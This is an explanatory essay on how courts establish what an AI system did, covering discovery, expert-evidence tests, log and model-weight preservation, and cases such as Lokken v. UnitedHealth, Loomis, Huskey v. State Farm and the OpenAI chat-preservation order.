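# How Courts Decide Disputes About What an AI System Did, and What Limits Their Capacity to Do It

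## What courts are asked to decide about AI systems, and what they need to do it

Courts increasingly have to decide what an artificial intelligence system did, why it did it, and how often. These questions come up in criminal trials, copyright suits, and disputes over insurance claims and hiring. In the United States, which has produced most of the rulings discussed here, judges and jurors answer them with no technical staff of their own, relying on the evidence that the two sides bring. The company that built the system usually holds most of that evidence.

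Courts have long dealt with one-sided technical evidence, including disputes over trade secrets, cost and lost records, as Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) acknowledge in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*. But in their view, the expertise and resources needed to examine an AI system are increasingly concentrated in the companies that make such systems, so a person with a good claim may have no practical way to prove it.

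### Two kinds of dispute

In some cases a party offers a system's output as evidence of something other than the system's own conduct. For example, TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA, computes a likelihood ratio, which is roughly how many times more probable the DNA found at a scene is if the defendant contributed to it than if someone else did. The jury has to decide who committed the crime, and the software matters only because the prosecution wants jurors to rely on that ratio.

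In other cases, the parties dispute what the system itself did. In *Concord Music v. Anthropic*, music publishers allege that the chatbot Claude reproduces lyrics they own. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, patients' families allege that an insurer used an algorithm instead of medical judgment to refuse elderly people care after a hospital stay. Cen and colleagues list *Lokken* among the cases where the defendant disputes the system's role, for instance by arguing that human staff made the final decisions. In such cases, a court has to establish whether the algorithm made any difference before it can decide whether the algorithm was wrong.

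The distinction matters most when the evidence is poor. A judge who finds a DNA program unreliable can exclude its result, and the trial continues with the prosecution's other evidence. In the lyrics case, the court can't decide whether a chatbot reproduced lyrics without some finding about what it produced, and if there is too little evidence, the side with the burden of proof loses. The two cases also call for different tests. A validation study (a test on samples whose right answers are known) is directly relevant to whether DNA software is reliable. For a chatbot, the court may need to know what it gave to millions of real users, which laboratory samples can't establish.

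The two kinds can overlap. Once a defendant challenges the DNA program, the program's behaviour becomes a dispute within the larger one. Rule-makers have so far concentrated on output offered as proof. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts the federal evidence rules, was reviewing proposed Rule 707, on the admission of "machine-generated evidence".

### Who decides what

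A trial judge rules on the law, settles disputes over who must hand over which documents and data, and decides which evidence the jury may hear. In federal courts, a magistrate judge, a judicial officer who assists the district judge, often handles the disputes over documents and data. On most questions of admissibility, the judge has to be persuaded only that a point is more likely true than not. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules notes that this standard does not appear in the text of Rule 104(a), which governs these questions.

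The jury, if there is one, finds the facts, such as whether the insurer's staff simply followed the algorithm. In a trial without a jury, the judge also finds the facts. A judge can decide a case without a trial, through summary judgment, when the two sides have no genuine disagreement about the facts that matter. The parties in the combined copyright litigation against OpenAI asked for summary judgment in September 2026 on whether training a model on copyrighted work is fair use (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

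Experts may give opinions, while ordinary witnesses mostly have to stick to what they saw or heard. Each side normally chooses and pays its own experts, so the judge or jury tends to hear two paid accounts of the same system. People who know such systems well and are independent of their makers are hard to find.

An appellate court reviews the trial court's decisions, considering questions of law afresh but giving the trial judge considerable latitude on evidence. It works from the existing record and does not run tests. If the trial court never looked at the logs, the appellate court can at most send the case back with an order to look at them.

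### How information becomes evidence

The burden of proof determines who loses when the matter remains in doubt. In most civil cases the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not, while in a criminal case the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The families suing an insurer must meet the civil standard for claims about an algorithm they have never seen.

Discovery, which English courts call disclosure, is meant to close that gap. At this pretrial stage, each side must hand over relevant evidence, including evidence that hurts it. Civil Rule 26(b)(1) limits discovery in federal cases to material that is relevant, not privileged, and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, a court weighs the importance of the issues, the amount of money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help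 resolve the dispute, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the likely benefit. Several of these factors conflict in an AI case. The developer's exclusive hold on the evidence favours production, but the volume of a chatbot's records counts against it.

If a party objects to disclosing material because it is secret, a judge can often issue a protective order instead of simply granting or refusing the request. The order limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. For software, a typical order lets a few named outside experts read the code on a computer with no internet connection and copy only short extracts.

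Cen and colleagues describe a "Catch-22" in this arrangement. The side asking for access must explain why it needs the material, but often cannot do so without having seen it. They add that the problem gets worse when the defendant bought the system from another company, because the developer is then outside the lawsuit and has stronger protection against compelled access. In the cases they reviewed, such barriers frequently decided whether a claim could go forward. They gathered those cases to identify recurring arguments, so their review does not measure how often this happens.

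Besides obtaining information, parties must show that their expert evidence is reliable, sometimes at a separate admissibility hearing. American courts use two main tests. The *Frye* standard, from a 1923 decision about an early lie detector, depends on whether specialists in the field generally accept the method. Under *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, the judge assesses reliability directly and may consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether it is generally accepted. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now sets out the federal test, which requires the side offering a qualified expert to show it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case.

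States choose which test for expert evidence to apply, but the choice may settle less than one would expect. Courts in California and New Jersey both applied *Frye*-based standards to TrueAllele and reached opposite conclusions about whether the defence could read its code. Neither test was designed for commercial AI models. Specialists generally accept neural networks as a technique, but a court can learn almost nothing from that about how one company's model behaved in a particular month.

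### What there is to examine

Source code is the instructions that people, and now often AI tools, write to make a program run. For older software, it is most of what there is to examine. A reviewer can read it line by line and sometimes find the fault.

The developer of a modern AI model writes code that adjusts an enormous collection of numbers, called weights, until the model does well on its training data, which is the text, images or records it learns from. The weights determine how the finished model responds. An expert who has them can run the model and probe it, but can't read them like code, and they contain no written rule about lyrics or nursing care. The training data can show what the model had the chance to learn, but not what it does in use.

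To establish what an AI system did in use, a court needs logs, the stored records of what the system received and produced. A chatbot's logs consist largely of prompt-output pairs, each containing a user's input and the chatbot's answer. The court also needs the version of the system that the claimant used. Developers revise and retire models, and they change the standing instructions added to every conversation and the filters that block certain answers, so testing the current product may reveal little about the earlier one.

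Even the right version of a model may answer the same prompt differently twice. A language model produces text in small pieces, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece. The software then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Small differences in probability compound over a long answer. If a model reproducing a song picks the correct next word 99 per cent of the time when it has made no mistakes so far, it will reproduce a hundred-word verse without error in about 37 per cent of attempts (0.99 to the power of 100). At 95 per cent per word, the figure falls to 0.6 per cent, or roughly one attempt in 170. Developers can adjust how random the draw is, and earlier messages in the conversation also change the probabilities.

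One screenshot of a copied verse shows that the system can produce it under some conditions, but not how often it does. A single failed attempt to reproduce the verse shows even less. Cen and colleagues note that nearly identical development procedures can result in different systems. A developer's description of its method, even an honest and detailed one, may therefore fit both a harmless system and a harmful one.

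### Adjudicative capacity

A court's adjudicative capacity is the number and difficulty of disputes it can decide properly with the judges, experts, time and money available. For disputes about AI, it depends on judicial time, independent expertise, money, access and computing power, all of which are scarce.

Judicial time is the easiest resource to measure. According to U.S. Courts' *Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026), the federal district courts had 677 judgeships in the year to June 30, 2026, the same number as in 2021, while total filings rose by 18.8 per cent over the previous year. There were 847 pending cases and 15 completed trials per judgeship. If a judge worked 2,000 hours a year and divided them evenly, each pending case would get less than two and a half hours. In practice, most cases need little attention, and senior judges and magistrate judges carry part of the load. Still,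 a judge who spends a week learning how a model generates text has a week less for several hundred other cases. Civil cases that reached trial took a median of 33.7 months to get there, long enough for a developer to replace the disputed model more than once.

Expertise has to be independent as well as good. Judges get some general help from the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, which distributes a reference manual on scientific evidence. The manual's fourth edition has new guides to computer science and to AI (Baker and Hobart, 2025, *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*). These guides can help a judge follow the argument, but someone else still has to examine the system.

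Money pays for the expert, the lawyers and the computers. Access covers the model, its training data, documentation and logs. Computing power is easy to overlook, but an expert who receives a large model's weights can't run it without specialised hardware and supporting software.

Cen and colleagues argue that more of one of these inputs can largely make up for less of another. An expert who cannot inspect a model's internals may learn about as much by sending it a great many queries, given enough computing power and the user logs. That seems right for questions about how often something happens, but it is less convincing for questions about why, because different internal causes can produce the same outputs. Each substitute for access also costs money, in hardware or expert hours. Proportionality requires the expense to fit the stakes, so a patient contesting a bill of a few thousand dollars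 cannot justify an examination that costs a hundred times as much.

Judicial time is the hardest input for parties to buy, and the other inputs take up some of it. Narrow access to the AI system leads to more motions for the judge to rule on, while wide access leads to more expert reports and more disagreement between them. A judge may also need expert advice to rule sensibly on access, before either side's expert has seen the system. The parties can relieve some of this pressure, for example by paying for a special master to manage the technical disputes, but the judge remains responsible for the decision.

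### How many suits there are

There is no official count of AI lawsuits in the federal courts. Their published caseload profile sorts civil cases under headings such as contracts, civil rights and intellectual property, but has none for AI, so the available numbers come from private trackers. The fullest are for copyright. *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), a map from the AI litigation site Chat GPT Is Eating the World, shows 139 American suits as of August 31, 2026, up from 91 on the site's March 15 map, or nearly nine new suits a month. The pace seems to have held, since Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counts eight more filed in November. The 139 include some suits that have settled or been dismissed, so fewer are pending.

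Injury and consumer claims are also growing. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) gives an unofficial count of around 80 suits against OpenAI by injured people and state attorneys general, in addition to 29 over copyright. Eight states filed their suits on October 14, 2026. Each filed separately, although *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical. Nobody appears to have a comparable count of suits over automated decisions in insurance, hiring or public benefits, where the person affected may not know that an algorithm was involved.

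These numbers are small compared with the 359,059 new federal civil cases in a year. Even if all 139 copyright suits had arrived that year, they would have made up less than one per cent of the intellectual property filings. The strain comes from how much work each case takes, and from different courts having to examine the same few products. In April 2025, judges reduced some of this duplication by combining a dozen copyright cases against OpenAI before one judge in Manhattan. OpenAI was still the only AI company with copyright suits combined in this way in June 2026, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Parallel litigation in 100-plus copyright suits v. AI companies produces litigation quagmire* (2026), which predicted that the key legal questions would take years to resolve.

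### The order of the work

A court meets its tasks in a rough sequence, and an early mistake is expensive to correct. The first task is to define the question precisely enough for an expert to test. A complaint that a chatbot copies songs, for example, leaves open which songs, which version of the chatbot, and how much copying counts. Meanwhile, the logs and the disputed version have to be preserved, which may require a court order within weeks of filing. The court then rules on access to code, weights and training data, experts who can use that access have to be found, and the court may appoint a neutral expert or a special master. Only then can the system be examined, by testing a sample of its inputs and outputs, by a full technical review of how its developer built it, or by some of each. If the answer is still unclear, the judge has to decide who bears the consequences. When thousands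 of people have the same complaint about the same system, the courts also need a way to do all this without starting again for each person.

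## Turning the dispute into a question that can be tested

The legal claim determines how much technical work a case needs. If an insurer promised that doctors would make its decisions, a patient who sues over that promise has to prove who made them, and could win even if the insurer's algorithm predicted patients' needs very well. A patient who sues because the predictions were poor needs many other patients' records and experts to review them. Cen and colleagues want judges to use the same reasoning when parties dispute how much access a claimant should get, starting from the least that would let the claimant establish the facts the law requires. In their example of a biased hiring system, that means query access to the system, information about how the employer used it, and possibly a sample of real applications.

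### Five questions and their proof

Most disputes about an AI system's conduct can be reduced to one or more of five questions, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

If a claimant needs to prove only that the system did something at least once, one authentic example is enough, such as an output that matches the developer's own log. Proving that a system never does something is much harder, because a thousand tests without a failure don't rule out a rare one.

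If the claim depends on how often something happens, the court needs to know how many relevant uses there were and how many went wrong. An expert can count both in the full records or estimate the rate from a random sample. Examples the claimant picked can't be used to estimate the rate, however many there are.

A court that knows a system gets 5 per cent of cases wrong still doesn't know whether this claimant's case is one of them. The useful evidence is the record of that case: what information went in, which version of the system processed it, what came out, and what the staff did next.

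To prove that the output caused the decision, a claimant has to show that the decision would probably have been different without it. Code rarely helps, because employees at one company may follow a program's recommendations closely while employees at another ignore the same program's recommendations. Staff instructions, performance targets and records of employees disagreeing with the software are more informative.

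Finally, a party may dispute whether the developer built the system as described. This question is the most likely to require reading the code. Cen and colleagues cite FST, a DNA program whose code left out some of the less informative locations on the DNA. The documentation did not mention this step, and later work showed that the step could overstate the likelihood of guilt. Tests on known samples might have exposed the wrong numbers, but probably not their cause.

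### *Lokken*: who made the decision?

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The family blames nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing them with similar past patients. Lokken had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to the federal health insurance for older Americans. The plan's documents said that UnitedHealthcare's "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" made decisions about care.

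The Lokkens and other families brought seven claims. Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of them in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) because federal Medicare law already regulates how insurers decide on coverage. To rule on those claims, the court would have had to judge whether the denials, or the use of nH Predict to make them, were reasonable. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the related duty of good faith survived because the court could resolve them by comparing what UnitedHealth did with what its own documents promised. The court therefore largely no longer had to decide the most technical question in the case, whether nH Predict's estimates were any good.

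That helps explain what the families could and could not get in discovery. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ruled on their requests in March 2026, in the same court's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc.* (2026). She ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgment. The company also had to produce training material, records of its internal AI review board, and performance and pay records for the staff who recommended care. The order also covered documents about the savings the company expected when it bought naviHealth, the developer of nH Predict, and about government investigations into the company's use of AI for these claims.

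Elkins refused the request for nH Predict's data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines, finding them irrelevant to the contract claims. The families also did not get documents analysing whether the program met accepted medical standards. These limits seem mostly right for a dispute about who decided. Refusing the rules is the hardest part to justify, because the families allege that the program applied "rigid criteria" that employees had to follow. The rules might help if the other documents leave it unclear how much discretion employees had.

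Some of the most useful documents predate the program. UnitedHealth wanted to exclude documents from before July 2019, when it said it began using nH Predict, but Elkins allowed requests reaching back to 2017 so that the families could compare practices before and after. A Senate investigation had found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is consistent with the families' account, but any new managers or policies introduced at the same time could also have caused it.

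UnitedHealth also objected to naming everyone who had helped decide when to end coverage, because there were thousands. Elkins limited the request to staff involved in the cases of 300 members of the proposed class, but did not specify how to choose the 300. The court later extended the deadline for the whole production. *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* (Hilton, 2026) describes the production as tens of thousands of documents covering nearly a decade.

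By August 2026, the two sides were arguing over damages. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the families' lawyers wrote that members may have overpaid for insurance that did not include the promised review by doctors. UnitedHealth wanted to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts challenges to prices that regulators have reviewed. The choice of damages theory affects the technical work. An overpayment claim concerns the company's general practice and what the promise was worth to customers. Compensation for refused care would require evidence about each patient, including whether a doctor working without nH Predict would have approved more days. Expert reports and motions on whether the families could sue as a class were still to come.

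### The 90 per cent figure

The families allege that patients win more than 90 per cent of appeals against claim denials. Many accounts report this figure, the best known in the case, as a 90 per cent error rate for nH Predict. But Potter notes that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. The figure therefore covers only the few denials that were appealed, and even an error rate for all denials wouldn't show who made the decisions.

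Suppose that UnitedHealth denied care to 100,000 patients. At those rates, 200 would appeal and 180 would win. Even if every successful appeal exposed a mistake, the appeals would not show how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. The error rate could be anywhere from 0.18 per cent, if none of them were, to 99.98 per cent, if all of them were.

People who appeal are not a random sample of those denied coverage. Those with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case the 90 per cent reversal rate would be too high an estimate for everyone else. But very sick patients with nobody to help them may have strong cases and never appeal. An appeal may also succeed because of new medical records or because the company stopped contesting it. The families themselves allege that UnitedHealth pays claims that reach the late stages of appeal to avoid a final ruling. If so, some of the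 reversals in their 90 per cent are weak evidence that the original denial was wrong.

High reversal rates are also common elsewhere. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers together denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12 per cent of those denials and won more than 80 per cent of the appeals. These figures cover many insurers and kinds of care, so they aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason not to attribute a high reversal rate to nH Predict alone. To estimate the real error rate, independent doctors would have to review a random sample of all denials without knowing whether the patient had appealed. Measuring the program's contribution would also require a comparable group of decisions made without it.

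### *Loomis*: what can a general study show about one person?

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales, and the judge cited the scores among the reasons for refusing probation. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated how the program weighed each factor as a trade secret.

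In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and couldn't check the scores without knowing how the program calculated them. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument. It reasoned that he could check the 21 questions and answers in the report, such as how many times police had arrested him, and could argue that other evidence showed the scores were wrong.

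The court also relied on general validation studies, though their results were mixed. New York officials had found the accuracy of the reoffending scale satisfactory. In California, a 2007 review found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 study there found that COMPAS was reliable but that its violence scale fell short of the conventional standard. Nobody had completed a study of offenders in Wisconsin.

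The justices therefore set conditions on the use of the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat them as the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision. Any report containing the scores must warn the judge about the secret weighting, the lack of a Wisconsin study, concerns that the program rates minority offenders as riskier than they are, and the need to keep checking the program as populations change.

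These safeguards may satisfy the legal standard for sentencing, where the ordinary rules of evidence do not apply, but they don't establish that Loomis's scores were right. Even if every answer on his form was correct and the program worked well on average, it might have weighed one of his answers badly or compared him with an unsuitable group. The justices wrote that they were "not in a position to evaluate or opine on the scientific reliability" of the research, and a written warning seems unlikely to equip a trial judge to evaluate it.

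A modest test could have gone further without making the code public. An expert under a protective order could have re-entered Loomis's answers, checked that the scores matched, and then changed one answer at a time to see which ones affected the scores. Northpointe could also have identified the comparison group. No test could establish whether Loomis would reoffend, because COMPAS only predicts how people with similar records behave as a group. If 60 in every 100 people with his scores reoffend, even a complete review of the code wouldn't show whether he would be among them.

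It was also unclear whether COMPAS had affected the sentence. The trial judge cited "risk assessment tools" when imposing it, but later said it would have been the same without COMPAS. That may well be true, but neither side had a practical way to test it. In 2017, a federal judge in Houston was harder to satisfy in a dispute over secret scores for teachers.

### The defence that a human decided

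An organisation accused of letting software make its decisions often replies that the software only helped and a person decided. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, has said nH Predict is not used to make coverage determinations. If that is true, it is nearly a complete defence to the contract claims. The court has treated it as a factual question to decide on the evidence, so Optum's statement has not stopped the families from getting that evidence. In September 2025, the court also refused to limit the first stage of discovery to decisions about the named patients.

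In *Huskey v. State Farm Fire and Casualty Company*, two Black homeowners allege that State Farm's software sends more of Black customers' insurance claims for extra scrutiny. According to their complaint, algorithms separate "high touch" claims, which might be fraudulent or complex, from simpler ones. They cite a 2021 survey in which Black policyholders were 39 per cent more likely than white ones to have to submit extra paperwork. In 2023, a judge found that the homeowners had plausibly linked the disparities to the company's policy (Bloomberg Law, *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms*, 2023).

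Cen and colleagues report that State Farm admits to using almost two dozen automated or rule-based tools but argues that employees handle claims individually. That argument matters because a class action needs at least one important question with the same answer for every member. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, the Supreme Court held in 2011 that a policy of leaving decisions to individual managers did not provide such a question. If each State Farm employee exercised independent judgment, the homeowners may have to sue separately, and few of them could afford an expert to examine the software for a single claim.

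A shared algorithm doesn't guarantee a class action. In April 2026, a federal appeals court voted 10 to 7 to decertify a class of owners who challenged how State Farm had valued their 90,000 written-off cars. The company was entitled to show that it had paid particular owners a fair price, as Bloomberg Law reported in *State Farm Wins Bid to Decertify Totaled Car Value Class Action* (2026).

In *Huskey*, the judge limited the first phase of discovery to the tools that screen out potentially fraudulent or complex claims. The court denied the homeowners' motion to compel discovery in January 2025, and discovery was still continuing in February 2026, more than three years after they sued, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*. Starting with the tools makes sense, but to test State Farm's defence, the homeowners also need to know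 what employees did with the claims the tools flagged.

The defence was more effective in Canada, where immigration officers use software called Chinook to process visa applications. Chinook condenses applicants' details, can show a risk indicator from another system, and offers officers standard reasons for refusal. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), the government said Chinook merely displayed information. Cen and colleagues report that the court accepted that the officer had reasoned freely and found the officer's working notes and the risk indicator irrelevant. The department deleted Chinook's spreadsheets daily, so they were no longer available.

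The government answered the concern about the risk indicator well, since the system had not assigned one to this applicant. Its answer about the display is less convincing, because an officer who sees only part of an application may decide freely and still miss something important. A lawyer in the Chinook litigation raised a related concern in *Jahanian v. Canada* (2024). Officers who doubt an applicant's honesty must give the applicant a chance to respond, but they can refuse an application for insufficient evidence without doing so. If the standard reasons lead officers to record doubts about honesty as gaps in the evidence, applicants lose that chance, even though a human chose the reason. A court could investigate this by comparing refusals and requests for a response before and after the software was introduced.

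Whether the defence is fair depends on the harm the claimant alleges. In *Huskey*, the alleged harm includes extra paperwork and delay. An employee's free decision about the final payment doesn't answer that complaint if software had already chosen who would face extra scrutiny.

Where the final decision is in dispute, the defence is strongest if staff saw the underlying facts, had time to consider them, and could reject the recommendation without penalty. Potter reports that naviHealth had a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days nH Predict projected, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. If the evidence confirms this, a doctor's signature on a denial would carry much less weight. Frequent agreement with the software is weaker evidence that staff deferred to it, because both may have been right. Cases where an employee initially disagreed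 with the software are more useful, because they show whether the final decision followed the employee's view.

The table gives the least expensive test that would usually be adequate for each question.

| Question | Evidence needed | Cheapest adequate test |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system ever do this? | One authentic example from the disputed version | Match the example to the developer's log, or reproduce it |
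| How often does it do this? | Records of all relevant uses, or a random sample of them | Review a random sample, with a definition of error agreed in advance |
| Did it do this in one person's case? | That person's inputs and output, and the version used | Check the inputs, run them again, and change one at a time |
| Did it cause the decision? | Staff instructions, targets and overrides, and decisions from before the system arrived | Examine cases where staff and software first disagreed |
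| Did the developer build it as described? | The description, the code and the design records | Compare the disputed component with its description |

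## Preserving logs and the version of the model in dispute

An expert needs the disputed version of the model to re-run a claimant's inputs, and the developer's log to check a screenshot against it. Developers replace models every few months and delete records on a schedule, so this evidence may be gone before a claimant finds a lawyer.

### What it takes to re-create an answer

The weights are the most important thing to preserve, because nobody can test a retired model if the developer hasn't kept them. Cen and colleagues point out that an update can have the same effect. Storage is a minor obstacle, since a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one drive. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

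Weights alone don't reproduce what a user saw. The developer's standing instructions to the model, known as the system prompt, may include a rule against quoting song lyrics. An expert who gets a verse out of the model without that prompt can't tell whether ordinary users could have done so. Safety filters also matter, because they can block an answer after the model has written it. If the expert tests the model without its original filter, it may produce answers that users would never have seen, while a filter added after the lawsuit may block answers that they would have seen.

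A model's settings can matter as much as its version. The best known is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. The software raises each word's probability to the power of 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose that for each word of a hundred-word verse, the model gives the correct word a probability of 0.9 and a single wrong word 0.1. At a temperature of 1, it completes the verse without error about once in 38,000 attempts. At 0.5, the correct word's probability rises to 0.988 and the model succeeds in about 29 per cent of attempts. An expert who doesn't know the original setting could honestly report either figure.

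Many chatbots also search the web or a collection of documents and add what they find to the prompt. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison notes that *The New York Times* accuses OpenAI's models of copying its articles from both training data and retrieved text. If nobody kept the retrieved text, an expert may be unable to tell which source a particular copy came from. Asking the same question again may not recover that text, because the chatbot can only retrieve what is online now.

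A useful log entry records the conversation along with the model version, the settings and any retrieved passages. An expert needs all of these to run the prompt a thousand times under the original conditions and see how often the system gives the disputed answer.

### The duty to preserve and Rule 37(e)

In American federal courts, a party must start preserving relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, even if no judge has ordered it to. For a developer, that may mean suspending a deletion schedule or keeping a model it had planned to discard. Civil Rule 37(e) governs what a court can do when electronic information that should have been preserved is lost.

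Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) applies only if a party lost electronic information it should have kept, because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and further discovery can't restore or replace it. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting the claimant tell the jury about the missing logs. The rule doesn't specify which side must prove the harm, which matters because a claimant who has never seen the logs will struggle to say what was in them.

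A judge may impose the harshest sanctions only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information. The judge may then presume that the lost material was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do the same, or end the case in the other side's favour. Even extreme carelessness isn't enough. In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), the federal appeals court that covers New York held that the party seeking such a sanction must show that intent was more likely than not. Companies rarely admit intent, so judges infer it from circumstances such as deletions that began just after a complaint arrived or that affected only damaging records.

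A developer that retires models and deletes logs on a fixed schedule has an innocent explanation for most losses of evidence. The Canadian immigration department's daily deletion of its Chinook spreadsheets is an example. Applicants abroad have 60 days to ask the Federal Court to review a refusal, so the spreadsheet would almost always be gone before anyone could ask for it. Rule 37(e) does not apply in Canada, but even under that rule a judge would find it hard to treat a deletion that affected every applicant alike as an attempt to defeat one of them. To prevent such losses, the law has to set a minimum retention period in advance, and a sensible one would be the time limit for bringing a claim.

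Companies sometimes turn out to have data they said they did not have. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the company said it did not have the "collision snapshot", the video and sensor data that its cars upload after a crash. An expert for the plaintiffs examined the car's computer and found traces of the upload, and the file was found on Tesla's servers. Tesla denied hiding it on purpose.

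In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Jurors don't give reasons, so nobody can say how much the recovered file contributed. Rule 37(e) no longer applied to the file once it was recovered, because the rule covers only information that a party can't restore or replace. The plaintiffs could contradict Tesla because the wrecked car held a second trace of the data. A chatbot user normally has nothing comparable beyond screenshots or saved chats.

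### ChatGPT's deleted chats

A claimant who doesn't want to rely on sanctions after evidence is lost can ask for a preservation order. *The New York Times* and other news publishers did so in January 2025, because OpenAI was still deleting some ChatGPT conversations more than a year after the *Times* had sued. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused their request for "wholesale preservation" and instead asked OpenAI whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete, and what legal obstacle prevented it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025).

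By May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would do either without an order, and the publishers had given her reason to think that the number of deleted chats was significant. On May 13, she ordered the company to start keeping and segregating all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. Willison notes that the order covered chats meant to be temporary, as well as outputs for paying customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models, which the company had previously kept for 30 days.

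OpenAI (2025) asked Wang to reconsider the next day, in a letter citing "legal, contractual, regulatory, and ethical commitments" to its users. It also argued that it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add nothing. Wang replied with a hypothetical user who gets around the newspaper's paywall through ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit, and deletes those chats. If such users were common, the remaining chats would understate the copying. In her May 16 ruling, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025), she left the order in place but treated its relevance and proportionality as open questions. She invited the parties to propose limits, or a way to find out whether the deleted chats differed from the rest.

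At a hearing on May 27, she said that the user data would not become public and that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). OpenAI took its objection to District Judge Sidney Stein. Its filing, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), called the order "sweeping, unprecedented" and said no evidence in the record justified it. Stein upheld the order on June 26. He found it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used the model to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

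That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't establish the size of the effect, which could be large. OpenAI later cited an estimate by the publishers and their expert that between 0.001 and 0.006 per cent of conversations were specifically relevant to their claims. Suppose users deleted 100 million of a billion chats, and 0.003 per cent of the other 900 million, or 27,000, are relevant. If the deleted chats are equally likely to be relevant, they contain another 3,000. If they are ten times as likely, they contain 30,000, more than all the surviving chats. But users also delete chats about their health, money and relationships, so the deleted chats might just as well contain less copying than the rest.

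In October 2025 the parties agreed to end the arrangement, and OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats stopped as of September 26, after lasting about four and a half months. The law firm Duane Morris's *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) attributes the agreement to narrower terms, which targeted certain groups of users, excluded some locations and set an end date. OpenAI still had to keep most of what it had already saved and continue saving chats from accounts that the publishers identified.

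None of this could restore logs that OpenAI had already deleted. The publishers had also asked the court to make OpenAI identify the logs it had destroyed since the *Times* sued on December 27, 2023, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times accuses OpenAI of destruction of output log data* (2025). They would have trouble proving intent under Rule 37(e) for at least some of that period, since Wang had declined in January 2025 to stop the deletions. The two sides later chose 20 million conversations for testing, which the publishers picked from a list that OpenAI had supplied. If the list left out deleted chats, even a sample of that size can't show what those chats contained.

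### Half a billion records from Claude

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took a different approach with Anthropic. By April 2026, it had three related cases over song lyrics, according to its *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions* (2026). The legal news service Mealey's reported on July 30, in *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says* (2026), that Anthropic must keep a random selection of more than 500 million prompts and outputs, half from before January 28, 2026, and half from between that date and March 24. Anthropic must also keep records from the period that contain certain terms relevant to the dispute.

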